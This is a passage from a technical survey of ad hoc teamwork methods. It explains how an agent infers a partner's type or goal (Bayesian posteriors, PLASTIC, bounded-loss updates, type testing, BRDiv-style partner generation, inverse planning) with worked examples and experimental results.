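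A team with two or more partners raises a further difficulty. Suppose each of two partners is equally likely to be an A-player or a B-player, but they are never both the same. The sum posterior treats them separately and gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, although two of them never occur. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's correlated posterior scores whole combinations instead:

$$\Pr(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m\mid H^t)\;\propto\;P(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m)\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi_j(a^j_\tau\mid H^\tau,\theta_j)$$

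where $m$ is the number of partners. This recovers the correct probabilities in the example, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With ten types for each of four partners, the sum posterior keeps track of 40 probabilities and the correlated posterior of 10,000. With a single partner the two are identical.

For partners who occasionally change their behaviour, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also use a weighted sum in which recent actions have more weight and old ones eventually have none. A type that fitted badly at the start can then regain a high probability within a few steps.

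### What the theorems guarantee

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that the product posterior leads to correct predictions if the partner keeps one type, the list includes that type, and every type on the list has a prior above zero. For any margin $\epsilon$ there is a time after which

$$(1-\epsilon)\,P_{\text{agent}}\;\le\;P_{\text{true}}\;\le\;(1+\epsilon)\,P_{\text{agent}}$$

for every future course of play that can actually occur. $P_{\text{agent}}$ is the probability the agent gives to that course and $P_{\text{true}}$ is its real probability. The theorem does not say how long this takes.

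An agent can predict its partner's actions correctly without identifying the partner's type. Suppose the cooks play the onion-and-plate round repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before, and the partner is either stubborn or flexible. A stubborn partner always fetches onions. A flexible one fetches a plate if the ego agent fetched an onion in the previous round, and fetches onions otherwise. As long as the ego agent keeps fetching plates, both types behave identically, so every prediction is correct and the team earns 10 points a round, but the posterior stays equal to the prior.

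With a flexible partner, the team could earn 15 points a round by swapping jobs. But if the two types start out equally likely, the agent's posterior stays at 50/50, so it estimates that swapping would earn at most 7.5 points a round and stays with plates. Fetching onions for two rounds would reveal the partner's type, and on average this would raise the team's total score if more than seven rounds remained. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had argued that the method eventually acts optimally with a broad class of partners because the agent comes to know their types. That argument has a gap, because here the agent never learns whether its partner is stubborn or flexible.

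The sum posterior provably converges to the true type distribution, pure or mixed, if average overlap and average stochasticity both fall to zero as the game continues. Overlap is the extent to which different types choose the same action, and stochasticity is the extent to which types act at random. Under the same conditions, the correlated posterior converges to the true distribution when partners' types depend on each other.

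Albrecht and Ramamoorthy defend these conditions by arguing that learning programs usually explore less as they gain experience, and that a list of very similar types is wasteful anyway. The conditions look harder to meet with people, who may well remain somewhat unpredictable however long they play. All of these results also assume that the list includes the partner's true type, which no designer can guarantee for a human partner.

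### Tests in foraging and at a science exhibition

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested the method in level-based foraging, the grid game in which players sometimes have to combine their levels to collect food. They wrote four types by hand. One goes to the nearest food it can see, and another goes to the nearest food it can collect alone. The other two consider where the other players are, and one of these also checks whether the players' combined levels are high enough to collect the food.

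In one experiment, the partner switched between these types every 10 to 20 steps. The ego agent with the weighted sum posterior earned as much per step as a version that always knew the partner's current type. With the product posterior it earned significantly less.

A harder experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with two partners and eight food items. The partners could see only part of the grid, some of them were learning programs, and one in five changed type at random during play. The ego agent's list contained only the four hand-written types with unlimited sight, so none matched a partner exactly. The agent still earned over twice as much per step as three learning algorithms that started without any types, and over three times as much as they did when it used the weighted posterior. It finished about 83% of the tasks within 1,000 steps, compared with 73% to 75% for the other algorithms.

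Six people played the same 1,000 games in the ego agent's place and finished all of them. They also outperformed a version of the agent that knew the partners' true types, probably in part because people plan further ahead. Better identification alone would therefore not have brought the agent up to human performance. The experiment shows that starting with reasonable guesses about partners helps, but not that adapting beats a good fixed policy, because the agent was not compared with one.

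The trial with people took place at the Royal Society Summer Science Exhibition in London in 2012. The 427 participants were 9 to 72 years old, with an average age of about 17. Each chose one of two games and played two 20-round matches in random order, one with the type-based agent and one with a learning algorithm. They did not know which was which.

A group of 186 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agent's list held five types, including a player who always cooperates and one who copies the opponent's last move, and it planned ten rounds ahead. In over 28% of its matches, both players cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the learning algorithm.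 The agent cooperated only to raise its own score, because it had calculated that many of the types would return cooperation.

The other 241 people played Rock-Paper-Scissors. The type-based agent had a winning rate of 53.71%, and the learning algorithm 43.98%. Planning ahead contributed nothing, since the agent looked only one round ahead in this game. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute the advantage to the weighted posterior, which in this trial used only the last six rounds, so the agent quickly detected changes in people's tactics. By their count, people switched type about every two and a half rounds, but the count comes from the agent's posterior, so it may partly reflect changes in the agent's beliefs rather than in the players' behaviour.

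In both games, the agent's average total payoff did not differ significantly from the learning algorithm's. Neither game is ad hoc teamwork, since Rock-Paper-Scissors is purely competitive and a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can gain at the other's expense. The trial is evidence that a handful of simple types can predict people well enough to be useful over 20 rounds, but it did not test how a type-based agent performs with a person on a shared task.

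### Learning the list from past partners

Writing types by hand becomes laborious in complicated tasks. In *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2016), the agent instead builds its list from earlier partners. The algorithm, PLASTIC (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation), has two versions.

PLASTIC-Model learns a model of each past partner and plans with these models:

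1. Watch each past team for 50,000 steps and train a decision tree to predict a player's next action from features such as the positions of the others and the player's last two moves.
2. On joining a new team, give every model the same probability.
3. After each step, update the probabilities according to how well each model predicted what the team did.
4. Choose an action by simulating many possible futures, concentrating on the most promising actions.

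Barrett and colleagues draw one model for each simulated future, according to the current probabilities, and use it from beginning to end. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's recursion instead averages over the types at every simulated step, so it can plan for a partner who acts like type A and then like type B a moment later. Barrett and colleagues avoid switching models within a simulation because it can lead to situations that none of the models would produce.

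PLASTIC-Policy is for tasks that are too complicated to simulate well. It learns a separate policy for playing with each past team and stores examples of how play developed with that team. During a game, the agent finds the stored situation from each team that is most similar to the current one, then compares what followed it with what happens next in the game. The closer the match, the more probable the agent considers that team. It then follows the policy for the most probable team.

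Acting on the most probable type alone is simpler than weighing up every possibility, but it can lead to a different choice. In the onion example, an agent with a posterior of 0.58 for type A would fetch the plate, although the onion is the better choice. Mirsky and colleagues also note that ready-made policies cope better with large or continuous tasks, while planning with models of individuals suits new combinations of partners.

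### Why one odd action does not rule a type out

A learned model will sometimes be wrong about a partner it generally predicts well. Under Bayes' rule, one action that the model considered impossible reduces its probability to zero, while a poor model that spreads its predictions evenly survives. Both versions of PLASTIC therefore use a gentler update:

$$\text{loss}=1-P(a\mid m),\qquad w_{\text{new}}(m)\;\propto\;(1-\eta\cdot\text{loss})\;w_{\text{old}}(m)$$

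where $P(a\mid m)$ is the probability that model $m$ gave to the observed action $a$, $w$ is the model's current probability, and $\eta$ is at most 0.5. The loss cannot exceed 1, so before rescaling, a single action can at most halve a model's probability.

Suppose a partner fetches nine onions and one plate, and the list contains a model that always fetches onions and one that chooses at random. Bayes' rule eliminates the always-onions model because of the single plate. With $\eta=0.5$, the gentler update multiplies that model's weight by 0.5 and the random model's by $0.75^{10}$, or about 0.06. With equal priors, the always-onions model has a final probability of 0.90.

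The price is slower learning. In the original onion example, the choice of update even changes the decision after the same three observations:

| Update | Posterior for type A | Expected points, plate | Expected points, onion | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product (Bayes' rule) | 0.67 | 6.35 | 5.47 | Plate |
| Sum | 0.58 | 5.90 | 6.15 | Onion |
| Bounded loss, η = 0.5 | 0.58 | 5.88 | 6.19 | Onion |
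| Bounded loss, η = 0.1 | 0.51 | 5.56 | 6.65 | Onion |

The bounded-loss update can fail to converge to the true model when the partner acts partly at random, although Barrett and colleagues state that it always converges if the list contains that model. Suppose the partner is type A, and the list also includes the always-onions model. In five typical moves, the partner fetches four onions and one plate. With $\eta=0.5$, these moves multiply type A's weight by $0.9^4\times0.6$, or about 0.39, and the always-onions model's weight by 0.5. Over time, the wrong model therefore gains weight relative to the right one. The bounded-loss update suits lists of imperfect models of fairly predictable partners, while Bayes' rule is safer when the types are accurate and include the right amount of randomness.

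### Pursuit and robot soccer

Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC-Model in the pursuit game, in which four predators on a grid try to surround a prey that moves at random. The score is the number of captures in 500 steps. The partners came from 29 programs that computer science students had written for a course assignment, without considering ad hoc teamwork. For comparison, the researchers measured how each student's team scored with its own fourth member.

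On a 20 × 20 grid, an agent with only four hand-written models averaged 13.36 captures, compared with 9.97 for the students' complete teams. The agent improved the team because it planned better than the player it replaced, even though none of its models described the students' programs. It did better still when it knew its partners' true behaviour. When the agent learned models of 28 student teams and joined the remaining one, it again did better than that team's own fourth player. It also did so with teams from a different year's class.

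The robot soccer experiment comes closer to directly comparing adapting with not adapting. PLASTIC-Policy joined attackers from seven teams, most of them entrants in the 2013 RoboCup simulation league, and tried to score against a fixed defence. One alternative was a single policy that Barrett and colleagues trained on the combined data from all seven teams, which played the same way with every partner. Another tried the seven specialised policies and tracked how often each led to a goal.

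After five episodes, PLASTIC-Policy ranked the correct team first 90% of the time. In the smaller game, with two attackers and two defenders, it scored significantly more often than the combined policy throughout the 25 episodes shown. In the full game of four against five, it did so from the third episode on. It soon performed as well as an agent that knew from the start which team it had joined.

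The agent that judged policies only by goals needed about 1,750 episodes to catch up with the combined policy in the smaller game and 12,000 in the full one. Learning from goals is slow because the policies score at fairly similar rates and each episode provides only one noisy measure of a policy's quality. The partners' movements provide evidence after every action.

Adapting produced a modest gain. In the smaller game, the combined policy scored in 38.2% of episodes, while the agent that learned from goals levelled off at 41.8% once it had found good policies for its partners. The conditions also favoured identification, because every partner came from one of the seven teams the agent had already trained with. No humans played, and the partners did not learn during play.

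### Choosing a policy by predicted intent

Type lists have a new use in large partner populations, because a single ego agent trained with the whole population may settle on a compromise that does tolerably well with everyone. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) instead group the population into types automatically and train a specialist for each type. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe and intend.

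Ni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a signalling game of 16 rounds. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number. A correct guess earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and either player can opt out for 0 points. Bob learns the true number after each round, so he can work out Alice's code as they play. There are 24 possible codes that use each signal once. With few training partners, a single trained Bob did about as well as their method. As the number of training partners grew, the single Bob fell behind, while their method still performed well.

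In Overcooked, preparation has four steps:

1. Train ten pairs of agents, giving each agent random extra rewards so that the pairs develop different habits.
2. Measure how similar any two pairs are by how well their members play together:

$$s(A,B)=\frac{J_{AB}}{\tfrac12\,(J_{AA}+J_{BB})}$$

3. Sort the pairs into clusters with a method that also chooses the number of clusters, and train one best response to each cluster.
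4. Train a recurrent network for each cluster to predict what a partner from that cluster intends to do next, such as putting an onion in a particular pot. Train one more network on all the clusters together.

Here $J_{AB}$ is the average score of the two teams that result when pairs $A$ and $B$ swap members, and $J_{AA}$ and $J_{BB}$ are the scores of the original pairs. The similarity $s$ is the average cross-play score divided by the average self-play score. In the left-right game, $s$ would be 1 for two pairs that choose the same side and 0 for pairs that choose opposite sides. In one kitchen, this procedure sorted the ten pairs into three clusters.

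During play, the agent compares each cluster's predictions with those of the network trained on everyone:

$$D_i=\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\sum_{j=1}^{M}D_{\text{KL}}\big(c^{\,i}_{t'}[j]\,\big\|\,c^{\,\text{all}}_{t'}[j]\big)$$

Here $c^{\,i}_{t'}[j]$ is the probability that cluster $i$'s network assigns to intention $j$ at step $t'$, $c^{\,\text{all}}_{t'}[j]$ is the general network's probability, and $M$ is the number of possible intentions. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are equal. The agent follows the best response for the cluster with the smallest total. It starts with a random choice and can switch at every step.

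Unlike a Bayesian update, this rule never compares a prediction with what the partner does next. The partner's behaviour affects the choice only through the histories given to the networks as input. If the general network's output is wrong for an unusual partner, the agent will pick the cluster that most closely matches that wrong output.

Ni and colleagues tested the method in seven kitchens with ten partners it had not trained with. It matched or beat a single best response to the whole population in six kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they could see only part of the room. In Counter Circuit, the hardest layout, both approaches improved when the researchers increased the number of training agents from 5 to 75, but the method with specialists improved more. Average performance fell when they removed either the clustering or the selection step.

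A competing method also trained specialists for clusters but chose between them with a Bayesian update. It matched the actions of the partner's original training companion more often than Ni and colleagues' method did, but its average score was lower. Matching those actions is evidently not enough to secure a high return.

The agent also did better when it identified the partner from the whole episode so far than from recent steps alone. This is expected because these partners each kept to one strategy. The test partners came from the same training procedure as the population used to build the clusters, and Ni and colleagues did not test the agent with people.

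## What happens when the partner matches none of the known types?

An agent's posterior over its known partner types always sums to 1, even when none of them describes the partner. The agent can therefore become nearly certain of a wrong type.

### Confidence in a false type

In the earlier example, a cook fetches an onion with probability 0.8 (type A) or 0.3 (type B) and otherwise a plate. If the real partner fetches onions half the time, a typical run of 20 trips contains ten onions and ten plates. Under type A, such a sequence has probability $(0.8\times0.2)^{10}$. Under type B, it has probability $(0.3\times0.7)^{10}$, which is about 15 times as high. With equal priors, the posterior for type B is 0.94, although the partner is neither type. This false confidence typically grows with more evidence, and after 100 trips the typical odds are about 800,000 to 1 in favor of type B.

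The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly a type predicts the partner. If the partner takes action $a$ with probability $q(a)$, the divergence for type $\theta$ is

$$D(q\,\|\,\theta)=\sum_a q(a)\,\ln\frac{q(a)}{\pi_p(a\mid\theta)}$$

This comes to 0.223 nats per step for type A and 0.087 for type B. The difference of 0.136 adds up to 2.72 over 20 steps, and $e^{2.72}$ is about 15.

The same reasoning applies to any list of types with priors above zero. Each observed action adds one term to the logarithm of the odds between two types, and by the law of large numbers the average of these terms settles at the difference between the divergences:

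$$\frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{\Pr(\theta_1\mid H^t)}{\Pr(\theta_2\mid H^t)}\;\longrightarrow\;D(q\,\|\,\theta_2)-D(q\,\|\,\theta_1)$$

The posterior concentrates on the type whose predictions diverge least from the partner's behavior. That is the true type if the list includes it, and otherwise the closest approximation. With a partner who reacts to events, the divergence is averaged over the situations that actually arise, so the posterior can favor a type that predicts well in common situations but badly in rare ones.

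Short runs can favour type A instead. In about a quarter of 20-trip runs, the half-and-half cook fetches at least 12 onions by chance, which puts the odds for type A at 5.7 to 1 or higher.

How many points the team loses when the partner matches no known type depends on the task. In the round where the cooks must fetch different things, the team earns 15 points if the ego agent brings the onion and 10 if it brings the plate. If the partner picks at random, an agent convinced that the partner is type B brings onions and averages 7.5, the highest average possible with that partner. An agent convinced that the partner is type A brings plates and averages 5. If the partner instead strictly alternates between onions and plates, the counts of each are the same as before, so the agent still settles on type B and averages 7.5, but an agent that noticed the pattern would average 12.5.

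*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* says that posteriors rank types relative to one another but "are no measure of truth". In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's foraging experiments, when the partner was a learning program, the posterior often gave high probability to simple types that head for nearby food and ignore the other players. The mistake did little harm because the programs had learned to behave in much the same way.

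### When a wrong type is harmless

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy analysed this question for tasks that end, such as collecting all the food on a grid. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the task and nothing before that.

In their example, the partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent completes the task by matching the partner's action in any one round. The agent's list contains a type that always plays right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each correctly predicts only about half of the partner's actions, but both correctly predict right in the second round, so the agent finishes by then. If the list instead contains only a type that alternates starting with right, the agent chooses the wrong side in every round and never finishes.

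Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call a list like the second one critical. With such a list, the agent can get stuck in a set of states where the task is unfinished. It expects its actions to complete the task, but they never do, even though other actions would. Adding a model that learns from the partner's actions prevents this in the long run, provided the model eventually learns the partner's true behaviour.

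Their guarantees compare an ordinary agent, which relies on its list of types, with an informed agent, which plans the same way but always knows the partner's current and future types. The first three guarantees also require that the list is not critical.

| Guarantee for the ordinary agent | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|
| It has some chance of finishing if the informed agent does | It takes only actions that could really lead to completion |
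| It finishes with probability 1 if the informed agent does | It moves only to states the informed agent might have moved to |
| It is at least as likely to finish as the informed agent (without discounting) | It takes only actions the informed agent might have taken |
| It is at least as likely to finish within any given number of steps | A probabilistic bisimulation exists between the two |

In a bisimulation, the two agents make progress at the same rate, even if they do different things. Suppose a kitchen has two onion boxes equally far from everything else. An ego agent that assumes a wrong type might go to the left box when the informed agent would go to the right one, but the soup would be ready at the same time.

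Formally, let $X$ be the process with the informed agent and $Y$ the process with the ordinary one. A probabilistic bisimulation sorts the states into groups such that:

1. both processes start in the same group;
2. completed states never share a group with unfinished ones;
3. for any two histories $H_X$ and $H_Y$ that end in the same group, and for every group $\hat S$,

$$\mu(H_X,\hat S\mid X)=\mu(H_Y,\hat S\mid Y)$$

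where $\mu$ is the probability that the next state is in $\hat S$. Both processes then have the same probability of being in each group at every step. This includes the completed group, so their chances of finishing within $t$ steps are equal for every $t$.

Model-checking software, which automatically verifies properties of such processes, can test the condition efficiently. But the test requires the partner's true types, so a designer can run it only for partners they can specify in advance. The result also concerns only whether and when the task ends, so it does not cover losses such as the 5 points a round with the alternating cook.

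### Testing whether to reject a type

During play, an agent can test whether a type could plausibly have produced the actions it has seen. In the onion example, a type-B cook would fetch 10 or more onions in 20 trips with probability 0.048, and 20 or more in 40 trips with probability 0.006. A test at the 1% level would therefore reject type B after 20 onions in 40 trips, even though the posterior odds in favour of type B would then be 230 to 1.

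Simple counts are not enough when a type's action probabilities change with the situation. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, work first published in 2015, give a more general test. It uses a score $z$ that tends to be high when actions fit the type, and it computes

$$T(a,\hat a)=\frac1t\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\big[z(a^{\tau})-z(\hat a^{\tau})\big],\qquad p=\Pr\big(|T(\tilde a,\hat a)|\ge|T(a,\hat a)|\big)$$

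Here $a$ is the sequence of the partner's real actions, $\hat a$ and $\tilde a$ are sequences sampled from the type, and $z(a^\tau)$ is the score of the first $\tau$ actions. The test runs as follows:

1. After each real action, sample an action that the type might have taken in the same situation and add it to $\hat a$. Do the same for some further sequences $\tilde a$. Fifty were enough in the experiments.
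2. Compute $T$ for the real sequence and for each $\tilde a$.
3. Fit a bell-shaped curve, which may lean to one side, to the values from the sampled sequences.
4. Divide the curve's height at the real sequence's value by its peak height. Reject the type if this ratio is below 0.01.

The ratio only approximates $p$. For a symmetric normal curve, it falls below 0.01 about three standard deviations from the centre, where the true tail probability is about 0.002. A single check therefore raises a false alarm less often than the nominal 1% of the time, but repeating it at every step gives more chances for one.

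One of the scores divides the type's probability for each action the partner took by its probability for the most likely action, then averages the results. For type B, a plate scores 1 and an onion 0.43. A real type-B cook would average 0.83, and the half-and-half cook averages 0.71. Because these types' probabilities never change, the score depends only on how many of each item the partner fetches. A partner who repeats a fixed cycle of three onions and seven plates would probably pass as type B.

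Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps between players who followed random sequences of action probabilities. The hypothesis was correct in half of the interactions. With most combinations of scores, the test made the right decision nearly all the time, whether players had 2, 10 or 20 actions. These results are averages over all 10,000 steps, so they are weak evidence of how the test performs in the first few dozen, which matter most with a person.

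In 78 two-player games with partners who adapted to the other player, the test still seldom rejected correct hypotheses, but it was inconsistent at rejecting false ones. It can use only evidence from play. If a partner differs from the hypothesis only in how they respond to something the agent never does, no test of past actions can detect the difference. The stubborn and flexible cooks of the previous section pose the same problem. Accuracy improved considerably when the agent acted at random, but doing so in the middle of a task hurts performance on it.

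When an agent has rejected every type, one option Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest is a maximin strategy, which maximises the worst-case return. In the onion example, bringing the plate with probability 0.6 earns an average of 6 points whatever the partner does. But acting on the false type B earns 7.5 with the half-and-half cook, so a type that fails the test can still be more useful than no model.

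### Fitting a type's parameters

Sometimes a type has the right structure but the wrong parameter values. A single type that fetches onions with an unknown probability would cover type A, type B and the half-and-half cook. If the partner fetches onions on ten of 20 trips, the best estimate of that probability is 0.5.

Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, extended this idea to types with several continuous parameters. Their agent keeps one estimate $x^t$ of the parameters for each type and updates the posterior with it:

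$$\Pr(\theta\mid H^t)\;\propto\;\pi_p\big(a^p_{t-1}\mid H^{t-1},\theta,x^t\big)\,\Pr(\theta\mid H^{t-1})$$

A type can be any program, so the agent can learn the effect of a parameter value only by running the program with it. To save time, the agent can revise the parameter estimates for one type per step, favoring types whose estimates have recently changed the most. In the experiments, this worked about as well as revising all four types and took a quarter of the computation.

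Albrecht and Stone compared three ways of making the estimates. The simplest moves the estimate in the direction that makes the latest action more probable. Another keeps an approximate probability distribution over parameter values. The third, which led to the highest completion rates, searches for the values that best explain the whole history:

$$x^t\in\arg\max_x\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}\pi_p\big(a^p_{\tau-1}\mid H^{\tau-1},\theta,x\big)$$

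The experiments used level-based foraging. The partners were leaders, who choose their own targets, or followers, who go where they think another player is heading. Each partner had an unknown skill level, range of sight and angle of view. With the correct parameters for the true type, the agent completed 98% of tasks on a small grid and 79% on a larger one. With random parameters that it never revised, it completed 71% and 41%. Its false predictions often led it into endless cycles, as the theory of critical lists describes.

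The posteriors were wrong in the way the onion example suggests. On the small grid, the true type's final probability averaged 0.975 when its parameters were correct and 0.314 when they were random. With estimated parameters, it averaged 0.313, 0.401 and 0.482 for the three methods, and 0.574 for a more thorough version of the whole-history search. In every case, the agent ended with an average probability of over 0.9 on one type or another. Fitting parameters still raised completion rates substantially, and the thorough search came close to the rates achieved with correct parameters. However, it took more than a second per update, compared with about 0.05 seconds for the method that keeps a distribution.

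These experiments assumed that the partner's type was on the list and that only its parameters were unknown. If none of the listed types has the partner's structure, fitting their parameters cannot add it. With the alternating cook, the estimated onion probability would settle at 0.5, and the agent would still not predict the alternation.

### Building a model during play

A conceptual type, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy introduced alongside their original method, leaves the partner's behaviour open. The designer specifies only which situations the partner is likely to regard as similar. The agent then predicts that the partner will do what they did before in similar situations:

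$$\pi_c(a\mid H^t)\;\propto\sum_{\tau<t:\;a^p_\tau=a} f(t-\tau)\,\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{d(s_t,s_\tau)}{r}\right)$$

The function $d$ measures the distance between two states, $r$ is the distance at which a past state stops counting, and $f$ can give recent events more weight. If nothing similar has happened yet, the model gives every action the same probability.

If the designer treats two moments in the kitchen as similar when the partner's previous trip was for the same item, the model will learn within a few trips that the partner alternates between onions and plates. If the designer treats all moments as similar, the model will learn only that the partner fetches onions and plates equally often.

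Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tried four distance functions in foraging, each as the agent's only model of its partner. The most successful treated two states as similar if the partner was in the same place and the same food remained. With this function, the agent earned points at a good rate compared with an agent that knew the partner's type. A function that required identical states did worse, as did two graded measures of similarity. In a harder test, adding conceptual types to four hand-written types brought no significant improvement, because the hand-written types already covered what the partners did.

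A model learned during play is of no use at first. PLASTIC, the method of Barrett and colleagues, avoids this delay by reusing models or policies from past teams, but like any other list of known types, it works poorly when a new team resembles none of them. An agent can combine the two approaches by starting with ready-made types and adding a learned model as another candidate. The learned model's posterior probability then rises as its predictions improve.

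### Covering the possibilities beforehand

Another way to handle an incomplete list of partner types is to generate a better one before deployment. Earlier methods trained simulated partners to differ as much as possible in their actions or movements. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, argue that many such differences are superficial because the same best response works for all of those partners. If two players must meet at one of two landmarks, an ego agent trained with ten partners who each take a different route to the first landmark learns nothing about meeting at the second.

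Their method, BRDiv, trains $K$ partners together with a best response to each. Let $C_{ij}$ be the expected return when partner $i$ plays with the best response to partner $j$. BRDiv maximises

$$\sum_{i}C_{ii}+\sum_{i\neq j}\big[(C_{ii}-C_{ij})+(C_{ii}-C_{ji})\big]$$

Each partner should do well with its own best response and badly with the others. In one round of the left-right game, two left-players score a total of 20, while a left-player and a right-player score 60.

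Rahman and colleagues tested BRDiv in a meeting game, a foraging game and a simple cooking game, with populations of four to eight partners. They then trained an ego agent with PLASTIC-Policy, which needs only the partners and their best responses. This agent got higher returns with unfamiliar, near-optimal partners than agents trained on populations from the earlier methods.

The objective has a loophole. A partner can lower its return with the other best responses by recognising an unfamiliar player and deliberately ruining the game, for example by blocking the serving counter. An ego agent learns little of value from such self-sabotage. The balance between the two aims also matters, and in the version that Jing and colleagues used, the designer sets it by hand:

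$$\mathcal L(\pi_k)=-w_{\text{SP}}\,J(\pi_k,\text{BR}_k)+w_{\text{XP}}\sum_{j\neq k}J(\pi_k,\text{BR}_j)$$

Here $\text{BR}_k$ is the best response to partner $k$, and training minimises $\mathcal L$. They set $w_{\text{XP}}$ to 0.5 and $w_{\text{SP}}$ to 2.

*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) states more precisely what a population should achieve. The minimum coverage set is the smallest set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner:

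$$\text{for every }\pi_p\in\Pi\text{ there is a }\pi\in\text{MCS}\text{ with }J(\pi,\pi_p)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\pi_p)$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of all partner policies. The accompanying method, L-BRDiv, learns an approximation of this set together with partners that call for each policy in it. It treats the task as a constrained optimisation problem and solves it with Lagrange multipliers, weights that training adjusts according to how far each constraint is from being met. The designer therefore no longer has to tune the balance by hand. In the experiments, L-BRDiv found more members of the set than earlier methods and produced more robust ego agents. Self-sabotage remained a problem for future work.

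A complete coverage set is infeasible in most tasks. In one round of the left-right game, "go left" and "go right" are enough. Over ten rounds, a partner might follow any of 1,024 sequences of lefts and rights. No single policy can score the full 100 points with any two of them, because the two look identical until the round in which they first differ.

ROTATE, a 2025 method that the *JaxAHT* library includes, looks instead for partners with whom the current ego agent does poorly. It alternates between generating competent partners that maximise the ego agent's regret,

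$$\max_{\pi_p}\;\big[J(\text{BR}(\pi_p),\pi_p)-J(\pi_e,\pi_p)\big]$$

and training the ego agent with all the partners generated so far. If the ego agent always goes left, a right-player has the highest regret, 100 points over ten rounds. If the ego agent then learns to copy its partner's last move, a partner who alternates between left and right becomes a good choice, because the copier matches it in the first round at most. A partner with whom nobody can score has no regret, so the search has no reason to produce one.

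Regret is only as accurate as the estimate of what a best response would earn. If that estimate is too low, as some of *JaxAHT*'s were, the partner looks less informative than it is.

### Why simulated partners may still miss people

All three methods define a worthwhile partner by the task's reward. BRDiv excludes partners who earn low returns, on the grounds that no agent trying to maximise reward would behave like them. But people do behave like them, because they make mistakes, test the machine, or prefer tomato soup even when onion soup is quicker.

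Searching harder within the same space does not remove this limit. COLE, another method in *JaxAHT*, trains its ego agent more often with the partners it cooperates with worst. The agent still did best with partners from ordinary reinforcement learning, and *JaxAHT* suggests that COLE's population contained only conventions that agents discover by maximising return.

Two partners may also need different best responses for reasons that have little to do with conventions. *JaxAHT* notes that a best response can be so brittle that it fails when the partner's behaviour changes slightly. A population can then look diverse when judged by its returns even though its members behave almost identically, so the library also checks how different their movements are.

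Differences that BRDiv treats as superficial can matter to an agent that has to identify its partner. A person who wanders towards the second landmark needs the same response as a program that walks straight there. But an ego agent that has trained only with partners that walk straight to their landmark may misread the person's first few steps and set off for the wrong one.

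## How can an agent infer what a partner wants and can do?

A designer can list the goals a partner might have and let a planning program work out how someone with each goal would act, instead of writing a complete policy for every type of partner. The agent then watches its partner and reasons backwards from actions to goals, which researchers call inverse planning. The same reasoning works for other hidden causes of behaviour, such as how a person likes a job done, what they can do, or how willing they are to adapt.

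### From actions to goals

People do not always choose the best action for their goal, so most versions assume only that better actions are more likely. The standard formula is known as Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality:

$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the return under goal $g$ that the partner can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. The parameter $\beta$ is how rational the agent assumes its partner to be. At $\beta=0$ the partner acts at random, and at large $\beta$ it almost always picks the best action.

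Suppose a cook wants to make either onion soup or tomato soup, and the two are equally likely at first. For onion soup, fetching an onion is worth 2 points, a plate 1 and a tomato 0. For tomato soup, the values of the onion and the tomato are the other way round. With $\beta=1$, a cook who wants onion soup fetches an onion with probability 0.67, a plate with probability 0.24 and a tomato with probability 0.09. If the partner fetches an onion, the posterior for onion soup is

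$$\frac{0.67}{0.67+0.09}=0.88$$

If the partner fetches a plate instead, the posterior stays at 0.5, because both soups need a plate.

The conclusion depends heavily on $\beta$. With the same onion as evidence, the posterior would be 0.73 for $\beta=0.5$ and 0.998 for $\beta=3$, so an agent that overestimates its partner's rationality becomes certain too soon. Lerner (2024) warns in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* that simple algorithms often make this mistake with people.

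Each goal, together with $\beta$, defines a complete policy, so the agent can treat it as a type and update its beliefs as in the earlier sections. But the agent has less to learn from examples. In a kitchen with 1,000 states and six actions, a policy has 5,000 free probabilities, which a clone has to estimate from recordings. Inverse planning computes them from the rules of the task and only has to pick a goal from the list. With eight equally likely goals, three well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify the right one. The planner can also predict what the partner will do in situations that nobody has recorded.

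### Inferring the task

Melo and Sardinha (2015), in *Ad hoc teamwork by learning teammates’ task*, considered an agent that does not know which task to do. It receives no reward during play, so it has to work out the task from its partner's actions.

In their example, two purchasing programs at a company put together computer packages. Each package needs an LCD panel for the monitor and a motherboard for the computer. One program is better at building monitors and the other at building computers, so giving each the job it does better saves $2. When one of them breaks down, the ego agent replaces it without knowing which one it was. The ego agent should also order from the same supplier as its partner, so that the company pays for shipping only once.

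Each possible task is a table of payoffs. Melo and Sardinha assume that the partner knows the task and chooses a best response to the average of the ego agent's last $N$ actions. In every round, the ego agent does the following:

1. For each task, predict the partner's next action and find the ego agent's own best response to the partner's recent actions.
2. Combine these predictions and recommendations, giving each task its current weight, and take the highest-rated action.
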